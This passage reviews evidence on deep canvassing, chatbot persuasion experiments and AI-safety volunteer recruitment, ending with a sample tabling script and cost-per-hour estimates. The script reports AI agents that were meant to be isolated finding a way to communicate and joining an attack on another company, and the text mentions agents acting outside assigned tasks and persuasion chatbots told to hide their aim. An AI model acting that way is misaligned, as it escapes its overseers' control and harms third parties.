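The comparison with 14 years of changing attitudes to gay people is accurate, but it makes the result sound more impressive than it is. National averages move slowly, so even a modest change among a few hundred survey volunteers can equal a decade's movement in the average. Kalla and Broockman are more cautious in the later paper. They say many social psychologists would call these effects small, and that a campaign would need a very large number of conversations to change public opinion detectably.

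For someone planning an outing with inexperienced volunteers, 3 people in 100 is the safer of the two figures to start from. Even that may be too high, because it comes from doorstep conversations led by prepared canvassers, on subjects people have stories to tell about.

### Which part of the conversation matters

Organisers of the early campaigns thought the method worked mainly because voters told their own stories. Broockman seemed to agree in Scientific American's *How to Shift Anti-Transgender Attitudes*, where he said that the canvasser talks very little and, rather like a therapist, gets the voter "to do mental work".

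Later trials have cast doubt on this. In one of the 2020 trials, some canvassers showed voters a phone video of a transgender woman describing how a restaurant manager tried to force her to use the men's toilet, until other customers stepped in. They then discussed it without judging the voter's reaction, but didn't tell stories of their own or ask for the voter's. This worked about as well as a version that added personal stories from both people, although the trial wasn't precise enough to rule out a meaningful difference.

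Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, examined the question more directly, with three field studies and a survey experiment. They found that the effect was no weaker when canvassers didn't ask voters to recall a similar experience of their own. Hearing about the experiences of someone from the group in question, which the researchers call "perspective-getting", was enough.

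This result helps anyone training volunteers, because asking a stranger for a painful memory takes more nerve than telling a story. But it also makes the method depend on a suitable story, which requires someone who has been deported, turned away or insulted and is willing to say so. On a subject with no such person, the result is less useful to a canvasser.

Listening may still matter. In the immigration trial, Kalla and Broockman removed both the stories and the careful listening that went with them, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The video version kept the non-judgmental discussion. These trials therefore didn't test what happens when volunteers tell stories without listening.

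The phone trial suggests that meeting in person helps but isn't essential. Its effect was half the doorstep effect among everyone who answered, but close to it among people who started talking. Researchers have begun to replace the canvasser with a chatbot, as in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (2026) by Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues.

### Other policies, and effects that fade

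Almost all the evidence so far concerns prejudice against a group of people, but the method's supporters have applied it much more widely. The People's Action Institute's *Deep Canvass Institute 2021-2023 Impact Report* (2023) reports 245,838 conversations by organisations that had taken its training, with new scripts on policing, health care, voting rights and other subjects. Only a few of these campaigns have produced a controlled trial.

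One of them concerned a factual belief as well as a policy. During the 2022 midterm campaign, organisations in Missouri, Idaho and Georgia worked with Broockman and Kalla to talk to voters about the false claim that postal voting is full of fraud. Ten days after the visit, agreement that all Americans should be allowed to vote by mail had risen by 4.2 percentage points, and belief that postal voting contributes to fraud had fallen by 1.9 points. Common Dreams, which reported these figures from the organisers, gives no margins of error, so the changes, especially the smaller one, could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, people can come to support a policy without changing their minds much about the facts behind it.

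A trial in Los Angeles tested the method on jail policy and found that the effects didn't last well. Canvassers had more than 1,400 conversations with voters in mostly white neighbourhoods about a proposal to put fewer people in jail. In *Changing Dominant Carceral Attitudes*, a dissertation on the trial, Brock-Petroshius explains that half the conversations openly discussed racism against Black people in the justice system and the other half didn't mention race. The two versions worked about equally well, although earlier attempts to discuss racism had often failed or backfired.

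A week later, people who'd had either conversation were more supportive of the proposal and of similar policies. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025) reports that the effects had limited durability after people saw an opposing message, and again at six months. In Miami, by contrast, the effect survived a hostile advertisement. Fear of crime may be easier to revive than discomfort with transgender people, or the Miami result may have been unusually good. The jail trial also followed people for twice as long as the Miami trial, so any fading had more time to appear.

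Campaigners' own figures deserve more suspicion. People's Action said that its deep canvassing by phone in 2020 had cut Donald Trump's margin by 3.1 points among the voters it reached, and that this was about 102 times as effective per person as the average presidential persuasion programme. A switched vote changes the margin by two, so a 3.1-point cut requires only one or two people in 100 to switch. The "102 times" figure is nearly meaningless because Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the average programme's effect is about zero, and dividing by a number that close to zero can produce almost any result.

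Deep canvassing has also failed outright. Broockman, Kalla and Jasjeet Sekhon reported a door-to-door trial on abortion in which the stories didn't persuade people, so including a personal story doesn't guarantee that a script will work. Failures like this are easy to miss because campaigns have little reason to advertise them.

Climate change is an even harder subject for deep canvassing. Kentuckians for the Commonwealth, a campaign group, knocked on thousands of doors in 2021 and talked to hundreds of people about climate change. The group says it has seen the method change minds, but it is relying on canvassers' impressions. Kalla and Broockman call it an open question whether deep canvassing works on subjects like this, where people may find it harder to tell personal stories, although those who have lost a house to a flood have one to tell.

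## Whether a conversation can change someone's view of AI risk

There is no controlled trial of street conversations about AI extinction risk. The nearest direct evidence comes from people in a lecture hall who answered the same questions before and after an hour of talk on the subject.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superhuman AI. He made his case in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

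The main question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if AI companies carried on largely unhindered. People picked one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both surveys. Their average estimate rose from about 51% to 57%, although 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer.

| How much they had heard about the risk before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
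|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| Everyone (including one person who had heard nothing) | 89 | 29 | 6 | +6 |

The paper's summary reports a larger change, a rise in the median from 50% to 70%. The median can only move from the middle of one range to the middle of the next, so a few people changing their answers can shift it by 20 points. The average rise of 6 points therefore describes the audience better.

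Newcomers' views changed most, as you would expect if arguments work best on people who haven't heard them. But Kestin and Soares didn't ask people until after the event how much they had known beforehand. Someone who had just heard many surprising things might well decide they had known very little, which could have produced part of the pattern. The fall among experts comes from two people.

The audience was also unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book with "everyone dies" in the title, and they put the risk at about 50% before Soares spoke. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates, so although the talk was at Harvard, the results are weak evidence of how students would respond at a campus table. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left because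 they found the talk unconvincing.

The study had no comparison group that spent an hour hearing about another danger, such as pandemics. Some of the rise may therefore come from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, though the anonymous surveys reduce that risk a little. Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times more likely if upward moves really were more common than downward ones. This makes chance a poor explanation, but polite agreement would produce the same figure.

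One author gave the talk and the other chaired it, so both had reasons to hope it had worked, though they report the fall among experts and list most of these weaknesses themselves. The study is weak evidence that an hour with a practised speaker can move willing newcomers by around 12 points on the night, and a volunteer has perhaps ten minutes and far less practice.

### Long discussions with researchers and forecasters

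Older attempts to change informed people's minds have had mixed results. In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, who later founded Humans in Control, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI, including the argument that it could be dangerous. Gates chose 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to two major conferences. Five or six months later Gates emailed 86 of the researchers the yes-or-no question "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?" *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 82 replied and that 51% said yes. It also reports that 15%, possibly including some of the same people, said the interview had led them to do something new at work.

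These answers came months later, and before the release of ChatGPT made AI risk a common subject, so they are stronger evidence than a show of hands at the end of a talk. They are still hard to interpret. The question didn't ask which way people's beliefs had moved, so a researcher who had decided the argument was silly could have answered yes. The question also came from the person who had interviewed them. Gates thought newcomers might have been more likely to report a lasting effect, which would match the pattern at Harvard, but found it hard to tell.

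The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, tried much longer discussions in April and May 2023 (Rosenberg 2025, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*). It recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Over eight weeks of reading, forecasting and arguing, the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant spent 31.

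The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants didn't attribute their changes to the discussions. Three of the six worried people who lowered their estimates cited the attention AI had started getting from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the stalemate. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought about what had happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. A new fact is unlikely to overturn either starting point. The groups were closer on the broader question of whether AI would severely harm humanity over the next thousand years, with median estimates of 30% and 40%, so they disagreed partly about how soon and how completely things would go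 wrong.

The institute had picked these people because they disagreed, and they were already well informed, so they were about the hardest audience to persuade. A volunteer won't meet many people like them. When a visitor does have a carefully considered view, though, a ten-minute conversation is unlikely to achieve what 80 hours couldn't, and the volunteer might as well just enjoy it.

### Facts fail at the door and work on a screen

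Trials seem to conflict on whether volunteers should use facts or stories. In Kalla and Broockman's trial of canvassing about unauthorised immigrants, arguments had a detectable effect when canvassers combined them with personal stories and non-judgmental listening, but not on their own. Most trials with chatbots favour facts instead.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest set of these experiments in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political positions. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people's ratings by 10.6 points relative to a comparison group. Models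 told only to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3 points, and models told to imitate deep canvassing moved them by less than that.

The researchers also counted 466,769 checkable claims. Strategies that used more claims persuaded more people, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of one model, GPT-4o, remained.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested the role of facts more directly by removing them. Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, and a chatbot then argued against it. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale, but by only 3.8 points when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoning. Neither presenting the exchange as a debate nor halving the length of the replies made a clear difference. The trial could reliably detect only large differences,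 of six or seven points, so it could have missed smaller benefits of friendliness.

Stories may be useful to a volunteer as well as facts, since deep canvassing on immigration had an effect even when a chatbot did it. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to a conversation with a chatbot about either immigration or smartphones. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice (d = 0.12) and increased support for policies that help immigrants (d = 0.14). Human canvassers had about the same effect on policy support among people who started talking to them.

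Five weeks later, during the 2024 election season, prejudice was still 2.6 points lower on a 100-point scale. People changed most when the chatbot asked about their experience of immigration, they said they had none, and it then told them about a particular immigrant. Exchanges that only conveyed information didn't predict any change.

### Prejudice, policy and factual belief

Perhaps facts change people's beliefs about the world, and stories change their feelings about other people. Conspiracy theories are claims about what happened, so evidence can contradict them. Prejudice is partly a feeling, so someone can accept every statistic about immigrants and still dislike them. The two chatbot studies fit this explanation, because a chatbot does the talking in both but the subjects differ. However, the evidence about stories is only a correlation, and people who were already ready to change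 may have been more likely to have conversations that involved stories.

A bigger difficulty is that arguments about immigration also work on a screen. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people. In one, chatbots argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge local residents. Compared with an unrelated video, the chatbots raised support by about 20 percentage points, and a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 points. College fees are a narrower and probably less heated subject than immigrants in general, but the doorstep arguments had no detectable effect on policy views either, so the subject can't be the whole explanation.

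Chen and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that facts are always what persuades people. They reused the instruction that had worked best in the British trials, which told the model to provide facts and evidence. It made no difference on average, and it made one model, GPT-4.1, clearly less persuasive. The instruction may add little if a model would have used plenty of facts anyway, so the trial that removed the facts is the better test.

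*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) compared a chatbot, human persuaders and plain text as ways to move people towards the middle of a seven-point scale on whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants. The human persuaders held the opposite view to the people they were trying to persuade, and could earn a $1 bonus for succeeding. All three methods used the same list of arguments. Plain text did at least as well as conversation, though the differences between the methods were too small to tell from chance.

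According to Walter's summary, all three methods reduced polarisation, but the change after a conversation with a human was too small to distinguish from zero. The experiment also had no control group that went without the arguments. Because it excluded people who started with middling views, careless answers when people were asked again would tend to look like moderation. People who learned something new and trusted the source were more likely to change their minds, but enjoying the conversation didn't seem to matter.

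### People who have already made up their minds

If doorstep arguments about immigration failed because people already had firm opinions, facts should be more likely to change people's views of AI extinction risk, which many have barely thought about.

The conspiracy trials count against the simplest version of this idea. Participants typically rated their belief in the theory at about 81 out of 100, yet belief fell by several points even among people who called the theory very important to how they understood the world. Having heard many counterarguments before made no clear difference. Whether anyone has previously given the person a good reply may matter more. People who remembered earlier counterarguments as weak changed their views less, although they may just be people who think every counterargument is weak.

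This gives some support to the worry among AI safety campaigners that a clumsy first argument makes the next one less persuasive. It also suggests that a specific answer to a person's own reason for disagreeing might succeed where general arguments have failed. But the forecasters hardly changed their views after two months of specific answers from well-informed opponents, probably because they disagreed more about how to weigh the evidence than about what the evidence was.

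### Paid to listen

Chatbot trials usually recruit people who have agreed to take a survey for money, and who usually read it through to the end. People who answer the door may be busy with something else, and some end the conversation early. Most people passing on a pavement never start a conversation at all.

The trials also measure opinion at different times, which can affect their results. Most chatbot trials do so within minutes, while the doorstep trial did so after a week, long enough for politeness to fade and for people to forget some of what they had heard. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot matched its arguments about transgender rights to each person's moral values and raised support by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, but the gains were much weaker a week later. The comparison group had no conversation, so some of the initial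 gain may also reflect a desire to please.

The best evidence about human persuaders comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had people argue by text about ten British policy questions and compared the effect with that of a chat on a neutral topic.

| Persuader | Immediate effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
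| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The canvassers had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or listening than on facts, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the others. The persuaders chose their own style, so this is weaker evidence than a trial that assigned them to use either stories or facts.

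In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their chats. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the range of plausible values included zero. The AI persuaders' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The doorstep conversations with stories began with a much smaller effect but kept most of it for about four and a half months. The canvassers' final d of 0.08 would be about two points on a scale like the British one, more than remained from the human text chats. The subjects and delays were different, so this isn't a fair comparison, but a method with a larger immediate effect could easily have a smaller one months later.

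### When people know what the volunteer wants

A volunteer beside a sign about extinction can't hide the purpose of the conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested how knowing the purpose affects persuasion by having 1,500 British adults talk with a persuasive chatbot. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points when people saw no notice, and by 6.3 points when a notice described its purpose and quoted its instructions. Labeling it only as an AI made practically no difference.

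That result may overstate how much less persuasive volunteers become when a banner shows their purpose. The notice also revealed that the chatbot had instructions to conceal its aim, which would make most people wary. In the conspiracy trials, Costello and colleagues told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief fell by 9.1 points among these participants and by 10.9 points among those who weren't warned, a difference that could be due to chance. Stating their purpose honestly probably makes volunteers less persuasive, but the effect could be small.

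People who saw the full notice also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and supported stronger penalties for it. Volunteers therefore have a practical reason to say straight away who they are and what they want, because a visitor who works it out halfway through may distrust everything they have already heard.

### How many facts a person can supply

In the text trials, the AI's lead over human experts came largely from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to human speed and limited it to human-length messages, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

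Ordinary speech runs at around 150 words a minute, while the debaters, who were typing, produced about 34. In 95 seconds, a volunteer at a table could therefore say roughly as much as the AI wrote in one reply. The harder part is remembering enough true and relevant things to say. Listeners also can't reread what they missed, and someone who hears a stranger recite facts for 95 seconds will probably want to leave.

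Volunteers also have to be accurate, but in the trials accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart. In the larger British study, telling one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. A volunteer who exaggerates might therefore persuade just as many people on the day, so a group has good reason to check its volunteers' facts itself, because the public won't do so on the spot.

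Conversation may add less than volunteers assume. In the larger British study, a 200-word message had about two-thirds of the effect of a chat, and in the conspiracy trials a single tailored message had about four-fifths. These results are weaker evidence for leaflets, because people had agreed to read the messages.

### From other subjects to AI extinction

Arguments have some clear advantages on AI risk, because many visitors will be hearing them for the first time and most people don't know about recent incidents that they could check for themselves. Headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings slightly in a randomised experiment, and at Harvard newcomers' views changed most. If a few good facts can weaken a conspiracy theory that someone has believed for years, they should be able to change a vague impression that AI is just chatbots.

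A person who believes in a conspiracy theory is usually wrong about something that has already happened, so a chatbot can produce the records. But extinction from AI is a forecast, and no record shows whether it will happen. A volunteer can show that companies are trying to build systems more capable than people, and that AI agents have already acted outside their assigned tasks. The visitor still has to judge whether this could lead to human extinction, which informed people disagree about. Someone could therefore come away better informed about AI but no more worried about dying from it.

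Personal stories are poorly suited to conversations about AI extinction. In Kalla and Broockman's later trials, hearing about an outsider's experience was enough to change people's attitudes, but AI extinction has no excluded group for the visitor to understand better, and nobody has lived through it. Moving stories about lost jobs and people harmed by chatbots are evidence of nearer dangers. A researcher who left an AI company out of fear has a relevant story. Most volunteers can only describe how they came to worry, which shows visitors that the volunteer is sincere but teaches them very little about AI.

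The case for keeping the listening is stronger, because a visitor on a campus who feels lectured will leave before any fact can change their mind. Kalla and Broockman also think that people resist persuasion partly because giving way means admitting a mistake, though that should be a smaller obstacle on a subject where the visitor has never taken a side. Presenting the exchange as a debate had no clear downside in the conspiracy trials, but those participants would have lost their pay if they had left.

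After a good conversation, a newcomer who was willing to stop will most likely be a little more worried for a while. The 4.7-point shift that ordinary people achieved by text is probably a sensible first guess at the immediate effect, if the newcomer stays and listens. It could be too low, since seeing and hearing the speaker may help, or too high, since the debaters had picked the ten questions they expected to win. No one knows whether any of the effect would last for months. A change of opinion also might not lead to action, because *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated.

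### A sample conversation

In the example below, a student stops at a table and says that AI only does what people tell it to. The conversation would take about ten minutes, and the student would do at least half of the talking. It follows the order of a deep canvassing conversation, and its main argument comes from the chatbot trials.

| Step | What the volunteer might say | Support |
|---|---|---|
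| State the purpose | "I volunteer with PauseAI. We think AI could end up killing everyone, and we want governments to halt the riskiest projects. Can I ask what you think?" | Honest, but may weaken the effect |
| Ask for a rating | "From 0 to 10, how worried are you about that?" | Part of doorstep conversations that worked on prejudice; untested alone |
| Ask why, and listen | "What makes it a two?" | Same as above |
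| Answer with a fact | "In July, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents that weren't supposed to be able to talk to each other. They found a way, and about 700 joined an attack on another company." | Good support on other subjects; a guess on extinction |
| Say how you came to worry | "I used to think this was science fiction. Then I read what the companies say they're trying to build." | A guess |
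| Make the link to extinction | "They want systems that are better than us at nearly everything. If one of those stopped following instructions, I don't know how we'd get control back." | Mostly a guess |
| Invite an objection | "Some leading researchers think I'm wrong. Which part do you find hardest to believe?" | A guess |
| Ask for the rating again | "Are you still at a two?" | Untested alone |

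The volunteer has to choose a fact that addresses what the student said. If she had said that governments would step in, the story about the agents would be irrelevant, and the volunteer would need to know something about AI law. Tailoring the fact this way shows that the volunteer was listening, but it may persuade less than it seems to. In Hackenburg and colleagues' trials, giving the models information about each person added only about half a point.

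The whole conversation depends on the link to extinction, which is the weakest part of the argument. The Manhattan voters in *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk* readily accepted similar statements, but they may have been thinking of companies, so volunteers should say plainly that they fear the AI itself.

Inviting objections could backfire, as printed counterarguments seemed to in AI Impacts' first small poll. But a student with doubts will still have them after she leaves, and asking at least lets the volunteer hear them. If the volunteer has no good answer, it is better to say "I don't know" than to make up a fact.

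A student whose rating of AI risk rises from two to four by the end of the conversation may be worried or may just be polite. A student who stays at two has at least had a chance to explain why. If the student has only a minute, the volunteer can state the purpose of the conversation, ask what she thinks and respond with one fact.

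## Turning a conversation into action, and what an hour yields

A student whose rating goes from two to four in ten minutes is more worried about AI, but she hasn't done anything about it. If the volunteer doesn't ask her to do something before she leaves, she probably never will.

### From the clipboard to the first task

PauseAI tells organisers to make a clear request whenever they recruit, such as an invitation to a welcome meeting at the library at 7pm the next day. A student can say yes or no to that, but she could agree to "get involved" without meaning it. One request is enough, and Extinction Rebellion's *Guidance on creating flyers*, written for climate protesters, warns that people given several options often choose none.

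A passer-by with five minutes can act before leaving. At its letter-writing events, PauseAI wants people to write to Congress by hand and organisers to supply the envelopes and stamps. Volunteers could do the same at a table, and a finished letter is worth more than a promise to write one at home. A petition is quicker, but it helps with recruitment only if it has a column for contact details and a tick box for people who want to hear from the group.

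March for Our Lives, an American youth movement against gun violence, lists clipboards, pens and a sign-up sheet or scannable code among its tabling supplies. A name and an email address are enough for most purposes, and the *Get Involved* playbook forbids volunteers from collecting sensitive personal data. The volunteer should also note what the student cared about, so that whoever writes to her doesn't have to start again. Some groups use a chat group instead of an email list. An organiser at the University of Buenos Aires, commenting on *AI Safety University Organizing*, reported "moderate success" with leaflets that linked to a chat group.

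The next event should be soon and easy to find. PauseAI suggests leafleting for a protest exactly a week beforehand, at the same hour and ideally in the same place, because people who pass by at that time may do it every week. It also warns that a surprising number of newcomers give up when they have a street address but no directions inside the building.

Somebody then has to contact her, preferably within a day or two, while she still remembers the conversation. No group seems to have compared quick follow-up with slow. PauseAI sends new volunteers to an onboarding team, which invites each of them to a one-on-one call and asks them to help a local group, start one or join an online team. On the call, the organizer can learn what the student enjoys and agree with her on a first task, such as another outing beside someone experienced. Five people attended Chorus for Bores' *Weekday Canvassing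 (Morning)*, a shift for Alex Bores's congressional campaign that began with a short training session. Texting her a few days after the call to ask how the task is going takes almost no time.

### Easy entry or commitment first

PauseAI has tasks for almost any amount of free time, from five minutes sharing posts to five days a week on strategy. The argument for small tasks is that few people will commit to a cause they heard about ten minutes ago, and a small step gives the group a reason to suggest a larger one. PauseAI's British chapter uses events this way. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, its director explains that people sign up for a talk or conference more readily than for a protest, so the chapter holds the two close together and invites the audience to the protest.

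Organisers who prefer to ask for commitment first have usually had trouble with people who said yes too easily. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, a student group in Atlanta, sorted graduates of its introductory courses into six research teams and expects only two of the teams to produce anything publishable. It blames lack of time and a setup that made it easy to "say yes first and then slack off later". People who want to help run the group now do a two-week trial, which shows how quickly they reply and whether they finish things. In an online discussion of AI safety volunteering, one commenter argued that unreliable volunteers are worse than none, because others plan around them.

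Asking for commitment can also put people off. In the same discussion, a prospective member of the Torchbearer Community said it asked newcomers to read two documents, commit to regular work on AI safety and attend a video call every two weeks. The requirements reminded this person of groups that demand too much of their members, and they didn't join. Groups that screen people will also report better retention even if screening changes nobody's behaviour, because their figures exclude people who were likely to drop out.

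An easy first step makes more sense for strangers who stop at a table. The group can ask for commitment later, before it gives someone a job that other people depend on.

### How many people stay

AI risk groups publish few figures on how many people go from a first conversation to regular work. The best available figures start with people who had already applied for something or come to an event.

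| Group | Starting point | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech, policy courses | Everyone who began | About 85% remained at the end |
| Georgia Tech, technical courses | Everyone who began | About 50% remained at the end |
| Georgia Tech, self-study groups | About 40 people | 2 still work with the group |
| University of British Columbia, launch event | More than 50 people | 3 offered to help; 2 joined the core team |
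| University of British Columbia, first introductory course | 32 people accepted | 1 wanted to lead a group the next term |
| PauseAI UK | About 100 people who fairly reliably turn up | About 20 also give over 3 hours a month behind the scenes |

*Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes how students in British Columbia readily expressed interest but seldom acted on it. The group's stalls at two clubs' fairs produced around 100 expressions of interest, but only two people came to a small project day it held later. On a five-point scale, participants' average intention to pursue a career reducing catastrophic AI risks rose from 3.41 at the first session to 3.69 at the last. But 22 people answered the first time and only 16 the second, so the rise could have come entirely from less interested people leaving.

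*Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reports poor retention in the MIT group's programmes, perhaps because they started too late in the term. Enthusiasm tied to an event can also fade when the event ends. *What Happened After My Rat Group Backed Kamala Harris* describes a rationalist group in Louisiana that drew nearly 100 people to a rally in summer 2024. Its organiser tried to turn the weekly meetings into working sessions, but people preferred writing postcards to knocking on doors, and their enthusiasm collapsed after Trump won.

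### Changing an opinion and getting a signature

The British Columbia group measured what people intended to do and was disappointed by what they did. A much larger pair of experiments suggests that this gap between intention and action is common. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* recruited 14,779 British adults to talk with a chatbot for about seven minutes. Some chatbots tried to get people to sign a particular petition, while others discussed a neutral subject such as recycling. Everyone could then sign the real petition. The researchers counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition.

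The persuasive chatbots raised the share of people who signed petitions by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also made people more favourable to the petitions, but the approaches that changed opinions most weren't the ones that won most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match.

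Eight strategies are too few to measure a correlation well. By a standard calculation, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The correlations also compare strategies rather than individuals, so people whose opinions changed may still have been more likely to sign. The results for particular strategies are more informative. Giving people facts about the issue changed opinions most but raised signing least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through increasingly specific commitments raised it by 20.6. Chatbots that could combine all the strategies raised it most, by 23.7.

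Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

A group that judges its scripts by how far visitors' ratings rise could therefore drop the script that gets more people to act. It could also send volunteers to argue with sceptics when its most likely recruits are people who already agree. PauseAI UK has reached a similar view without a trial. It thinks other organisations and AI progress will spread concern, and sees its own job as giving worried people something useful to do. Changing opinions still matters to a group that wants public support for a law, but the group needs to measure it separately from action, because neither result can be inferred from the other.

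The signing figures are limited evidence about whether people would come to meetings. Researchers paid people to take part and instructed the chatbots to hide their aim, and signing took a minute. In the first experiment, people were asked to click up to 100 times to raise money for the cause. The persuasive chatbots added only 2.3 clicks, and this effect was not statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded. None of the petitions was about AI extinction. The comparison group could sign too, so the trial doesn't show how much difference asking makes.

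The planning strategy is easy to borrow, though. The volunteer can ask when the student's last class ends and how she'll get to the library, instead of saying "Hope to see you Tuesday".

### An hour of conversations

The Bores canvasser in *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk* guesses that a persuasive conversation has an effect of at least 15%. If this means 15 percentage points, six conversations in an hour change 6 × 0.15 = 0.9 minds on average. At an illustrative 3 points per conversation, the average is 0.18.

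Volunteers also have to travel, pack and set up. The table below adds one hour for this to every two hours of tabling and assumes that half the change fades within a few months, but both figures are guesses.

| | At 15 points | At 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Changed minds per hour at the table | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Per hour, with travel and preparation | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Per hour, after half has faded | 0.3 | 0.06 |
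| Hours for one lasting change | About 3 | About 17 |

The 3-point column could overstate or understate the hours needed. An effect of about that size lasted for months in the deep canvassing trial on immigration, so an estimate based on that trial needs no further deduction for fading and falls from 17 hours to about eight. But those conversations took 11 minutes each, and nobody can hold six of them in an hour. At three an hour, the estimate returns to 17 hours.

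*Gears for political races* gives similar estimates for votes. A good conversation might leave an undecided voter 70% likely to choose Bores, a gain of 20 points if "undecided" meant 50%. The post halves that gain because the voter may stay at home or be exaggerating. Three such conversations an hour would yield 0.3 votes, and the post estimates that most canvassers gain between 0.1 and 0.3 votes an hour. *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* gives a guess of one net vote for every five to ten hours. These estimates agree partly because they come from supporters of the same campaign, and none is based on a trial.

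Adding volunteers won't always increase results proportionally. *Gears for political races* argues that Manhattan could absorb about 50 canvassers at once before residents tired of them. A commenter who had worked with the Australian Greens was much more pessimistic and had seen canvassing in inner-city areas reach its limit with fewer than 100 volunteers. Few AI groups have enough people for this to matter yet.

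### An hour of leaflets, and the price of a volunteer

A volunteer who hands out 100 leaflets in two hours and spends another hour on travel and preparation averages 33 leaflets an hour. If they worked as well as the election leaflets, which produced one extra action for every 189 handed out, the volunteer would get 0.18 extra actions an hour, or one every five or six hours. At $1 a sheet, the leaflets for each extra action would cost $189. AI leaflets will probably do worse, and at a tenth of that rate, one action would take 57 hours. The vegetarian trials don't provide a usable estimate of how many people change their minds.

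The time it takes to recruit a lasting volunteer depends on how many visitors stay involved after the first conversation. Suppose one visitor in six leaves an address, one in ten of those comes to a meeting, and one in five of those stays for a year. At six conversations an hour, tabling would then produce one lasting volunteer every 50 hours. Travel and preparation add 25 hours, and messages and one-on-one meetings might add another ten, for a total of 85.

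A recruit who becomes a local leader for PauseAI US, at 5 to 10 hours a week, gives the group 260 to 520 hours in a year, while one who helps for three hours a month gives 36, which is fewer hours than it took to recruit them. A group short of helpers should therefore focus more on finding the few people who will take on a regular job than on the number who sign up.

Even 85 hours may be optimistic. At the stall in Wellington, only one of the 37 people who left an address came to the next workshop. If one in 37 came instead of one in ten, the time at the table alone would rise from 50 hours to 185. The 70 hours of tabling at four universities recruited nobody, but that could be chance, because a group that gains one volunteer every 50 hours on average would still get none in 70 about a quarter of the time.

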